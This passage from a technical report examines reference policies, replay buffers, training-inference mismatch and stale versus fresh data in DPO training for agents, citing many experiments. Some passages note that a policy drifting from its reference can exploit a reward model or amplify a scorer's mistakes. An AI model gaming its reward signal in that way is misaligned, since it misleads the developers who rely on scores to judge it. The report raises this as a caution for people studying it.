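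The mixture also gives recent pairs more influence. At odds of 6.8:1, a pair in which A won has a gradient weight of 0.13 if the early version generated it and 0.37 if the late version did. The margin measures how much the policy has changed since the agent generated the pair, and that change is larger for the early pair. With a frozen reference, both pairs would have the same weight. This favouring of recent pairs is an untuned side effect, but it may help because they are closer to the choices the agent now faces.

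The mixture's effect depends on β. At β = 0.1, the two targets are about 59,000:1 and 236,000:1, so the policy would choose A almost every time under either. But the recorded odds of whole actions can differ far more than fourfold between versions, because an action contains a written thought of many tokens. Most pairs also have only one label, so training never reaches a finite optimum. The recorded odds then affect how strongly each pair changes the policy, and for how long.

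*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) studies a related loss, which compares each pair with several reference models and adds up the DPO losses. A mixed buffer instead compares each pair with the one version that generated it, but in the example above both have the same optimum. The paper argues for merging the references into one before computing the loss. It proves that when the references are fairly close to each other, the merged loss corrects wrongly ordered pairs faster and changes the policy less on pairs it already orders correctly.

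### How repeated rounds let the policy drift

With recorded probabilities, each new round measures change from a policy that earlier rounds have already changed. The next table continues the example, with starting odds of 1:1 and a judge that still prefers A 75% of the time. Each round adds the same number of pairs and trains to its optimum at β = 1.

| After round | Frozen starting policy as reference | Recorded probabilities, newest pairs only | Recorded probabilities, all pairs kept |
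|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:1 | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| 2 | 3:1 | 9:1 | 5.6:1 |
| 3 | 3:1 | 27:1 | 8.7:1 |
| 4 | 3:1 | 81:1 | 12.3:1 |
| 5 | 3:1 | 243:1 | 16.3:1 |

Old pairs slow the drift considerably but do not stop it. Each round adds pairs whose reference is the latest policy, and their target odds are always higher than the policy's current odds. If the buffer keeps only the last five rounds, the odds eventually grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round.

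This kind of drift may be welcome when the agent's score is reliable. If A leads to more successful bookings, the agent should choose it nearly always, and the penalty for leaving the starting policy only discourages this. Xiong and colleagues make this argument for mathematics problems, where a correct answer is easy to check. They describe training with a fixed reference as optimising reward minus a divergence penalty, and training with a reference that follows the policy as optimising reward alone. The argument is weaker when the score comes from a model reading a screenshot, because the same process also amplifies the scorer's consistent mistakes.

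*BPO* is the most direct test of using the data-generating policy as the reference, on chat tasks with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Unlike a replay buffer, it uses each pair once and then discards it. On summaries of Reddit posts, the method won 89.5% of comparisons with human-written summaries, compared with 77.2% for training on equally fresh pairs with the starting model as the reference. On helpfulness, the rates were 93.5% and 90.6%.

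The gain could have come from using a better reference model, so the experiment also included a frozen reference much stronger than the starting model. It still did worse than the moving reference, which suggests that the gain came from keeping the reference close to the policy that generated the data. However, the same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the final results. A policy that moves further from its starting point has more room to exploit the reward model, and this experiment could not detect such exploitation.

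The moving reference also made training unstable. With a single set of LoRA weights (small add-on matrices that leave the main model unchanged), quality fell early in the run. Training five sets and merging them solved the problem, but using a moving average of the policy as the reference did not.

The loss suggests a likely cause. If the reference is exactly the current policy at every update, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, however well the policy has already learned the preference. β then only rescales the learning rate. This is close to the unweighted version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues had found could make a language model degenerate. Using recorded probabilities as the reference has the same effect when the current policy has just generated the pairs. As pairs age in a replay buffer, they restore some restraint, because their margins grow as the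 policy moves away from the version that generated them.

### When the winner and loser come from different versions

So far, both actions in each pair came from the same version of the agent. Trajectory-level pairs from a buffer often mix versions, for example by matching a recent success with an old failure. The derivation of DPO requires two β log Z terms to cancel, and Z depends on the reference policy. If the two trajectories have different reference policies, the terms no longer cancel, and the recorded probabilities no longer describe the preferences of any single policy.

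An attempt's age also affects the margin, because actions chosen by earlier versions of the policy tend to become less probable as it trains. Suppose the log-probability of each action in an old attempt has fallen by 0.2 nats since the agent wrote it. Over a 14-step booking, the old attempt's log-ratio is then −2.8, while an attempt the current policy has just made has a log-ratio of zero.

| Pair, at β = 1 | Margin before training on the pair | Weight in the gradient |
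|---|---|---|
| Both attempts old | 0 | 0.50 |
| Old failure, new success | +2.8 | 0.06 |
| Old success, new failure | −2.8 | 0.94 |

The policy has learned nothing about which attempt in these pairs is better, yet the pair with the old success influences training about 16 times as strongly as the pair with the old failure. Since earlier versions of the agent fail more often, a buffer will contain many pairs with old failures, which training nearly ignores. This may do little harm, because those failures show mistakes that the agent now makes less often. The strong pull towards old successes is more worrying, since it partly undoes what the agent has learned since then.

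Using the same reference for all pairs avoids this effect of unequal age on the recorded probabilities. If one frozen policy scores both attempts, the margin is zero whenever the current policy equals that reference, whichever versions generated the attempts. Pairing only attempts by the same version also works, and it removes the bias towards one version's phrasing described in the previous section. Agent Q's step-level pairs meet this condition whenever both actions come from the same search tree, because one version of the agent built the whole tree. The risk is greater when a developer applies the idea of recorded probabilities to whole trajectories from a mixed buffer.

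### Precomputing or refreshing the reference

Putta and colleagues present recorded probabilities as a way to avoid the computational overhead of a reference model. DPO in its simplest form does have this overhead. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the reference model doubles both the memory and the number of forward passes, in which a model reads a text to compute its probabilities. But precomputing a frozen reference's probabilities, as described earlier, also avoids most of this overhead.

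With a growing buffer, the frozen starting model must score each new attempt once, when it arrives. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts in each of ten rounds, training uses every attempt five times, and a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. Training then takes the equivalent of 150,000 forward passes, and scoring adds 10,000, or about 7%. The starting model need not be in memory during training, so the memory saving is the same as Agent Q's. Using recorded probabilities instead saves only that 7%, which is small compared with what it takes to run the attempts on a live site. The choice between recorded probabilities and the starting model's scores should therefore depend mainly on which reference policy gives a better agent.

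Developers can also refresh the reference, replacing it with the latest policy after each round and rescoring the whole buffer. All pairs then share one reference, so neither the mixture of versions nor the age of an attempt distorts the margin. However, rescoring everything each round gives up the saving in computation, taking 55,000 passes in total in the same example. Refreshing also makes the policy drift as fast as training only on the newest pairs, because old pairs no longer slow the drift. In the two-action example, refreshing the reference at odds of 4:1 sets a target of 12:1 even for pairs from the early version.

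| Source of the reference probabilities | Extra scoring passes in the example | Do all pairs share one target? | Effect of repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen starting policy, scored once | 10,000 | Yes | The target stays fixed |
| Latest policy, rescored each round | 55,000 | Yes | The target moves by the full amount each round |
| Probabilities recorded during generation | None | Only if one version wrote them all | The target moves more slowly when old pairs remain |

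Xiong and colleagues trained their Gemma mathematics agent for three rounds with either a fixed or a refreshed reference model, using β = 0.1 in both cases. The agent reached 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH with the starting model as the fixed reference, and 83.9% and 51.2% with a refreshed reference.

The comparison does not separate the effect of refreshing the reference from that of a weaker penalty. Three refreshed rounds at β = 0.1 have roughly the same target policy as a fixed reference at β = 0.033, but the reported runs with a fixed reference all used 0.1. A smaller β might have closed some of the gap. The same experiments show that moving away from the reference faster is not always better. With a refreshed reference, β = 0.01 gave the largest improvement in the first round but smaller ones afterwards, and its final scores were 81.7% and 50.1%. Xiong and colleagues attribute this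 to a loss of variety. An overconfident agent makes similar attempts each time, which leaves fewer useful pairs for the next round.

Updating the reference model during training can help even without new data. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) kept the preference dataset fixed and changed only the reference. Its hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps. Its soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's at every step.

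Their explanation starts from the fading gradient weights. DPO often lowers the probability of winners as well as losers, and the lost probability goes to texts outside the dataset. By then, the margins are large and the loss is nearly flat, so further training does little to reverse this. Copying the policy into the reference resets all the margins to zero and the weights to one half. In 100 runs of a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the data. Both kinds of reference update reduced that probability and raised the probability of the winners.

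*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the benefit differently, with a divergence penalty that grows until it dominates the loss. The DPO loss has no separate penalty that could do this. Instead, the shrinking weight on pairs that already have large margins limits further learning, which fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation better.

On summaries of Reddit posts, updating the reference model improved DPO's win rate by 8.4% with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that models with an updated reference produced better answers than models with a fixed one at equal divergence from the starting model. This is evidence against the idea that refreshing the reference only has the effect of a smaller β. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, and the setting differs from that of an agent that rebuilds its data each round, since the tasks were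 single-turn and the best update interval in one set of tests was 512 steps.

All moving references share a disadvantage. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that updates may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor. If a scorer wrongly rewards bookings for the wrong party size, using the frozen starting policy as the reference limits how far this error can move the agent. If the reference follows the agent instead, each round starts from a reference that already includes the previous round's error.

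### When generation and training software disagree

Using recorded probabilities assumes that two programs running the same model compute the same probabilities, which is often false in practice. Developers usually generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with other software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Because computers round numbers, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists other causes, including lower numerical precision during generation and different ways of combining several operations into one.

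*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap between the log-probabilities that the training and inference programs gave each token, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The average gap in a batch was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one sentence from a larger model, the two programs disagreed about which token was most likely.

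When the reference probabilities come from the generator and the policy's probabilities from the training software, differences between the two programs' values enter the DPO margin. The log-ratios are then nonzero even before the first update. These differences do not average out, because the generator chose the tokens. The training software therefore assigns them a lower log-probability on average, and the expected gap equals minus the KL divergence between the two programs' distributions. If the average gap is 0.0005 nats per token, a winner with 2,000 action tokens starts with a log-ratio of −1 and a loser with 6,000 starts at −3, so the loss begins with a margin of 2β in favour of the shorter attempt.

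Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect of length in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. When both programs used BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, the mismatch over a whole response grew with the response's length. With FP16, another 16-bit format, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller. FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers than BF16 but represents them with eight times the precision.

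The size of the gap also depends on the type of model. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found only small gaps in an ordinary dense model, but occasional very large ones in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, and this affects every later layer. Agent Q's WebShop model derives from Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, while the Llama 3 model it uses on OpenTable is dense.

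In reinforcement learning, such gaps can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compared vLLM with VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. In one pair of runs with a mixture-of-experts model that differed only in the generator, the average score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and rose to 0.534 with VeXact.

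DPO should be less sensitive to the gaps, although none of these experiments tested it. Policy-gradient methods that correct for a mismatch multiply each token's gradient by a ratio of probabilities, which can be very large. DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio, multiplies it by β and passes the result through a sigmoid. If the two programs disagree about a token by a factor of 1,000, the margin changes by 6.9β, or 0.69 at β = 0.1. The pair's starting weight then moves from 0.5 to about 0.33 or 0.67. A single bad token therefore has a limited effect, and small disagreements that add up over a long attempt are probably the greater risk for an agent.

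DPO also has an easier remedy, which is to compute the reference probabilities with the same software as the policy's, so that an unchanged policy has a margin of zero. The reference does not have to match the sampling process, because it is the point from which the loss measures change. By contrast, Yu and colleagues insist that the correction in reinforcement learning needs the raw probability that the generator recorded, because the correction has to account for how the tokens were really sampled.

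A developer can arrange this by scoring the new attempts with the training software right after collecting them. The training software still holds the model version that made them, so no second model is needed. Scoring takes one forward pass per attempt, the same as precomputing a frozen reference, which removes Agent Q's remaining advantage in computation. Substituting recomputed probabilities for the generator's own is less safe in reinforcement learning. In the VeXact experiments, GRPO deteriorated with either kind, and with recomputed probabilities the reward eventually collapsed to almost zero.

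Rescoring cannot remove the difference in token probabilities that arises because the agent acts through one program and learns through another. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities, measured after the update, had moved opposite to the direction training intended, compared with none when using VeXact. Besides switching to FP16, developers can remove the difference at its source by making both programs do arithmetic in the same order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) achieved identical probabilities for every token in vLLM and FSDP this way, with an 8-billion-parameter model. For a long-lived buffer, the match would also have to survive software upgrades, because an upgrade can change the rounding for new attempts while the stored probabilities stay the same.

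Sampling settings can cause a much larger error than rounding. Developers often generate text at a sampling temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and exclude the least likely tokens. Qi and colleagues switched both settings off when they compared the two programs so that the probabilities would be comparable. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, odds of 4:1 between two tokens become about 10:1. If the buffer records these sharpened odds, the DPO target for a pair with a 75% preference at β = 1 becomes about 30:1 instead of 12:1, and each further round sharpens the policy again. A buffer meant for DPO should therefore store the model's probabilities before any sampling settings are applied.

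## How does on-policy preference training differ, and what does old data cost?

Online DPO and replayed DPO can use the same loss, β and frozen reference policy. They differ in whether the pairs are new or come from a buffer of older attempts. The derivation of the loss showed that this difference would not matter with unlimited comparisons of every possible action, but it often does with a few thousand attempts. Several teams have measured the size of the effect.

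### One round of each

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) presents online DPO as a short algorithm for chat models. For the booking agent, each round begins with a batch of requests. The current agent makes several attempts at each request, a judge labels some pairs of attempts, and the agent takes a training step on those pairs. The next round uses the updated agent.

In a round of replayed DPO, the learner draws stored pairs from the buffer, or builds them from stored attempts, and takes the same training step. New attempts may enter the buffer in the meantime, but the update does not have to wait for them.

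| | Online DPO | Replayed DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the attempts | The current policy | Any version still in the buffer |
| Age of the label | New | Often as old as the attempts |
| Attempts needed for each update | At least two per request | None |
| Uses of each attempt | Usually one | Many |
| The policy's newest mistakes | In the next batch | Absent until new attempts enter the buffer |

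Oh and colleagues also compared choosing pairs at random with a rule that picks the prompts the policy is least certain about and then the pairs with the largest implied difference in reward. The rule did not consistently improve the win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Their explanation is that answers from the current policy are already informative, so almost any pair is useful. This may not be true of old attempts in a replay buffer.

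### Coverage in numbers

Suppose an early version of the booking agent skipped the party-size menu once in 1,000 bookings. In 500 stored attempts from that version, the mistake appears 0.5 times on average and has a 61% chance of never appearing. Later training rewards the agent for finishing bookings, with the side effect that it now skips the menu 10% of the time. A batch of 500 fresh attempts from the current agent contains about 50 examples of the mistake. Most of those attempts fail, so the next updates make the mistake rarer. The early version would have needed about 50,000 attempts to produce as many examples.

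The same arithmetic applies to a good action. If the agent has started offering the nearest free slot when a restaurant is full, 50 examples are enough to estimate how often this works to within about 7 percentage points (one standard error). The old attempts are almost no help in estimating this.

Fresh attempts have a limit too, because a useful action that the current agent still takes only once in 1,000 attempts is as rare in new data as in old. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise describes online preference training as reshaping what a model already does, since the data can contain only what the model produces.

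### What the theory proves

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* formalizes this argument as a theorem. It represents each response as a list of numerical features and measures how much each combination of features varies in the data. If a feature hardly varies, comparisons reveal little about how much it matters. The coverage number C is the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, of the variance under the best policy to the variance under the policy that generated the data. A larger C means worse coverage.

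For a single action, the feature is whether the agent takes it. If the best policy takes it 10% of the time, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the data come from a policy that takes it once in 1,000 attempts, the variance is about 0.001, so C is about 0.09 / 0.001 = 90.

Let R be a bound on the distance between the starting policy's parameters and the best policy's, and ε the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

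$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\Big(C,\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\times\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

The offline bound applies to any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses. On-policy DPO avoids it by training in rounds, each using a new batch of comparisons between the current policy's responses. The first batch comes from the starting policy and must contain at least about C comparisons. Training on it moves the policy closer to the best one, which improves coverage. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

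If C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs about a million comparisons, while the on-policy learner needs about five rounds of 10,000, or 50,000 in total. In the single-action example above, where C is 90 and R is 4.7, both formulas give about 9,000. In this theory, on-policy training has a clear advantage only when the starting policy covers the best policy very badly, and even then it still needs the first batch of comparisons.

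The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the judge labels according to those preferences, and that the policy's log-ratios are weighted sums of fixed features. The best policy must be representable with these features and must vary in every one of them. The theorem also assumes that each prompt gets a single response, that each round trains to the exact minimum of the loss, and that the reference policy stays fixed. A large language model meets few of these conditions. The proof's constant is also at least 2,800 before accounting for the number of features, so the formulas show how the need for data grows but not how many pairs a developer should collect.

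The offline bound applies only to data from the starting policy, so it need not limit a replay buffer that keeps receiving attempts from newer versions of the policy. The theorem is also no reason to discard old pairs. If every pair shares one reference policy and training reaches the exact minimum, an old pair adds a little information and does no harm.

The paper even describes a method that benefits from fixed data. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution chosen before training so that every combination of features varies enough. This removes the dependence on C, and two rounds are enough. Finding that distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text. Still, the result shows that well-chosen old data can make up for poor coverage.

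### How old can the pairs be?

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the age of the training data. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches and then trained on them one after another, so the last mini-batch was N − 1 updates old when it was used. Each run had 256 updates, so the policy generated new summaries before every update at N = 1, but only four times at N = 64. One reward model labelled the training data, and a larger one scored the results in place of human judges.

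PPO did best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, but its win rate fell as N grew further. The older data slowed the policy's progress along the curve of win rate against divergence from the starting model, but did not change the curve itself.

With fresh data, PPO performed best. As the data aged, online DPO held up best, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. RLOO, a policy-gradient method without PPO's second network, also lost much of its performance. Since online DPO generates two summaries per post and PPO only one, Noukhovitch and colleagues checked whether the extra summary explained the difference. They fine-tuned a model on only the better of two summaries, and it did not hold up as the data aged. They concluded that DPO may tolerate old data because it contrasts the better summary with the worse one.

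Larger policies were less affected by old data. The 410-million-parameter runs at N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best trade-off, while the 2.8-billion-parameter run came close to it even at N = 64. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect.

These results justify running generation and training at the same time on separate chips. Each update then uses data from one step earlier, and neither set of chips has to wait for the other. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model this way and also with fresh data. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, but the one trained on slightly stale data took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of problems with stale data and 52.2% with fresh data, and using stale data cut training time from 218 minutes to 129.

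Lanchantin and colleagues tested a wider range of data ages on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included GRPO. As before, s is the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and scores on two chat tests judged by GPT-4o, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
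| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | Not reported | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, fresh data only | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on MATH500 and 44% on AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates (s = 100) was enough to close the gap in mathematics. On the chat tasks, s = 100 was too unstable to use, perhaps because the training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the learner went through in 32 updates. On Arena-Hard, s = 10 scored 7 points below online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but less than 2 points below with an older GPT-4.

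Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with this judge, and the difference on MATH500 was within the margin of error. GRPO learns from a group of answers to each prompt, while DPO learns from two. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one in DPO, but this made no substantial difference.

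The age of the data may not explain the whole gap between offline and online DPO here, because in some runs the reference policy changed with the generator. In those runs, fresher data came with the weaker restraint described in the previous section.

### Reusing the same attempts

A larger N or s makes the data older, but it does not let each answer serve more updates. In both experiments, an older copy of the policy still generated new answers for later updates. The main attraction of a replay buffer for an agent is that one resource-intensive attempt can serve many updates, and testing this benefit requires a different experiment.

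*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares two versions of DPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that scored 31.97 on AlpacaEval 2 before training. The model generated pairs of answers, and a reward model labelled them. One version made three passes over the first round's pairs, while the other generated new pairs for each of three rounds.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Uncorrected |
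|---|---|---|
| One round of fresh pairs | 39.83 | 37.64 |
| Three passes over the first round's pairs | 41.26 | 41.18 |
| Two rounds of fresh pairs | 43.16 | 40.99 |
| Three rounds of fresh pairs | 45.44 | 43.54 |

After the first round, two more passes over old pairs added 1.4 points, while two more rounds of new pairs added 5.6. On general-knowledge benchmarks the two versions were close, and the one that reused its pairs was slightly ahead on some. Reuse did worse on Reddit summaries, where five passes over old pairs were compared with five rounds of new pairs. Its win rate stopped improving early and then fell, while the version with new pairs kept a large lead.

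The comparison gives both versions the same number of updates, but the on-policy version gets three times as much data. This is fair for a chat model, which needs few resources to generate answers. For the booking agent, suppose that making an attempt takes ten times the resources of training on it once. If training on one round's attempts takes 1 unit, the two extra passes take 2 units and the two extra rounds take 22. Reuse would then add about 0.7 points per unit, compared with about 0.26 for fresh attempts. But the gains from reuse soon stop, and only new attempts improve the agent further.

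Noukhovitch and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made up to three updates on each mini-batch. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the extra updates gave a higher win rate from the same number of generated summaries, but the policy had moved further from its starting point at any given win rate.

### An online run replayed in random order

When these experiments appeared, researchers already knew that offline preference training tended to perform worse than online training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had investigated why. The study used IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the sigmoid loss with a squared error, and T5 models, most with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled a dataset of answer pairs in place of human judges. The offline policy trained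 directly on those labels. The online policy trained on its own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same dataset.

Both policies therefore depended on the same original labels, yet the online policy did better on all four datasets at equal divergence from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the difference.

| Suggested cause | Test | Result |
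|---|---|---|
| The dataset covers too few kinds of answer | Train on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on one chat dataset |
| The stored answers are too poor | Use answers from a finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The offline policy ranks answers badly | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of new answers | Offline policies ranked stored answers better but wrote worse ones |
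| The contrast with a loser does harm | Fine-tune on the better answer only | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The models are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed but did not close |

The random-order test is the closest of these to a replay buffer. The shuffled data contained the same pairs as the successful online run, so its overall coverage was identical, but the pairs no longer matched the policy being trained on them. Early updates used answers that only a much later policy would generate, and late updates used answers from near the start. In a run of 4,000 updates, a randomly placed pair is on average about 1,300 updates away from the policy that generated it.

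A growing buffer never contains answers from later versions of the policy, but its data can match the current policy almost as poorly as fully shuffled data does. If the learner samples evenly from a buffer that keeps everything, the average age of the sampled data over a 4,000-update run is 1,000 updates. A buffer with an age limit is more like another of Tang and colleagues' tests, in which they shuffled the data only slightly. Performance stayed level at first, then dropped sharply as the shuffling increased.

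The coverage theorem cannot explain this result. It assumes a loss with a single minimum, which training reaches whatever the order of the pairs. Training a large network stops long before any such minimum, so it matters which actions each update makes more or less likely. Doubling the probability of a good action changes the agent's behaviour in only 0.1% of attempts if the agent currently takes that action once in 1,000 attempts, but in 10% of attempts if it currently takes it 10% of the time. Pairs from the current policy consist mostly of actions the agent often takes, so updates on those pairs change its behaviour more.

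Off-policy data may hurt larger models less. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between the online run and its shuffled copy shrank with larger policies on two of the three datasets they tested, and Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that older data affects larger policies less. Both teams used models that are small by current standards.

### When another model's answers work better

Some experiments found the opposite. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* trained three models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either the model's own new answers or a public dataset of answers from other models. The same preference model labelled all the answers. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

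| Source of the pairs | Llama 3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B | Phi-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, then other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, then own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

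Llama 3, which had already had extensive instruction training, improved more from training on its own answers every time. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, improved more than twice as much from other models' answers in the first round. In the second round, its own answers worked far better, but only if the first round had used other models' answers. Phi-2's score hardly changed in any condition. With 805 test questions, a score near 5 has a sampling error of almost a point, so most of the differences between Phi-2's scores could be noise.

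The paper proposes that training has two stages. A weak model first needs varied data to learn what the judge prefers, and a stronger one then needs high-quality data to refine its answers. To separate the effects of variety and quality, the experimenters trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than the public dataset but less varied. In the first round, this raised Zephyr's score to only 13.5, about the same as training on its own answers did. In the second round, it raised the score from 20.8 to 29.3, which beat training on the public dataset but not training on Zephyr's own answers. These results fit the proposal, but with only one model and three sources of data, other differences between the datasets could also explain them.

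The paper also gives a rule for choosing which answers to train on. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's own answers with the stored ones. If the stored answers win more often, the model should train on them, and otherwise on its own. Before training, Llama 3's answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After Zephyr had trained on other models' answers, its own won 66%. (The printed formula for these percentages swaps the two counts, but only the reading used here agrees with the paper's algorithm and results.) The rule was wrong once for these three models, for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers.

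Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a similar pattern with preference pairs from one much stronger model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. A lightly trained Mistral model improved far more with Qwen's pairs than with its own. Two more thoroughly trained models did slightly better with their own pairs, although a reward model rated Qwen's answers higher.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 3, 8B | Gemma 2, 9B |
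|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 22.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| Own answers | 48.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen's first few words, own continuation | 50.6 | 71.9 |

The best results, in the last row, came from mixed answers, in which Qwen wrote the first two to eight tokens and the model being trained wrote the rest. A better opening led to better answers, and the model being trained still wrote almost every token. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for the mixed answers but used published settings for training on the models' own answers, so tuning may explain part of the lead. Critical Step Optimization, described earlier, applies a similar idea to agents, except that another model supplies a single action instead of the opening.

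"Off-policy" can refer to a stronger model's answers or to a model's own old ones, and separating the two resolves most of the disagreement. A stronger model's answers are useful when the current policy almost never produces a good one, as was probably true of Zephyr before training. As the policy improves, it produces good answers itself, and these also have the advantage of being close to what it already writes.

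An agent's old attempts usually come from a weaker version of it, so they tend to be further from the current policy and worse than what it could produce now. The argument for training on a stronger model's answers therefore doesn't justify replaying old attempts. Rare successes are an exception. If the agent completes a difficult booking in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts contain about two successes. For that booking, the two stored successes serve the same purpose as a stronger model's answers, and discarding them after one update would waste the agent's most informative data.

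### Fresh attempts and an ageing judge

Part of the apparent disadvantage of old data may come from its labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) notes that iterative DPO usually adds a separate preference model to label new pairs, while offline DPO learns only from the original labels. In controlled experiments, Zhang found that this extra model was a key factor in iterative DPO's advantage. Zhang proposes training a preference model on the offline data, then training the policy on that model's predicted probabilities instead of fixed winners and losers. This also eases the problem of pairs with a single label, since a predicted preference of 80% corresponds to a finite margin.

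The labeller cannot explain everything, however. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the same reward model at every N, and older data still did worse.

Online training also makes the judge's task harder, because the changing policy produces answers unlike those the judge learned from. Tang and colleagues saw their preference model's accuracy decline during online training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that online DPO with a small labelling model may give poor results unless that model keeps learning as the policy changes.

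*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where offline DPO outperformed online DPO. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of its own answers, scored by an external reward model. On tests in Danish, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. The paper attributes the difference to a feedback loop in online training, where the reward model overrates some of the policy's answers and training on those scores makes the policy produce more of them. Offline DPO avoids this loop because it never scores the policy's new answers. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from one model and one reward model.

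Oh and colleagues found that when a weak reward model judged harmlessness, some online DPO runs won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting model, while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The measured win rate therefore has to be paired with an independent check of the model's abilities.

The booking agent's developers can update old labels without collecting new attempts. If the buffer keeps each attempt's final screenshot and action record, an improved judge can rescore the attempt with a single call, without loading any web pages. This corrects old scoring errors, but it does not bring the attempt closer to what the current agent would do.

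### From single answers to whole attempts

Nearly all of these experiments used single answers to single prompts. Researchers often train agents offline on whole trajectories. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, builds about 21,000 preference pairs from a research agent's attempts before DPO begins. There are no equivalent controlled tests of data age for agents, and there are reasons to expect old data to reduce performance more in that setting.

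A chat model's prompts stay the same when its policy changes, but an agent's histories change with its policy. Suppose the early booking agent searched by date first in 5% of attempts, and the current one does so in 80%. Of 500 stored attempts, 25 reach the page that follows such a search, compared with 400 of 500 fresh ones. If the next choice has shifted just as much, only about one stored attempt shows what comes after it, compared with 320 fresh ones. Even if all the stored data is correct, little of it covers the pages where the agent now spends its time. Generalisation helps, since choosing a time works in much the same way whichever route led to the calendar, but single-answer experiments don't show how much it helps.

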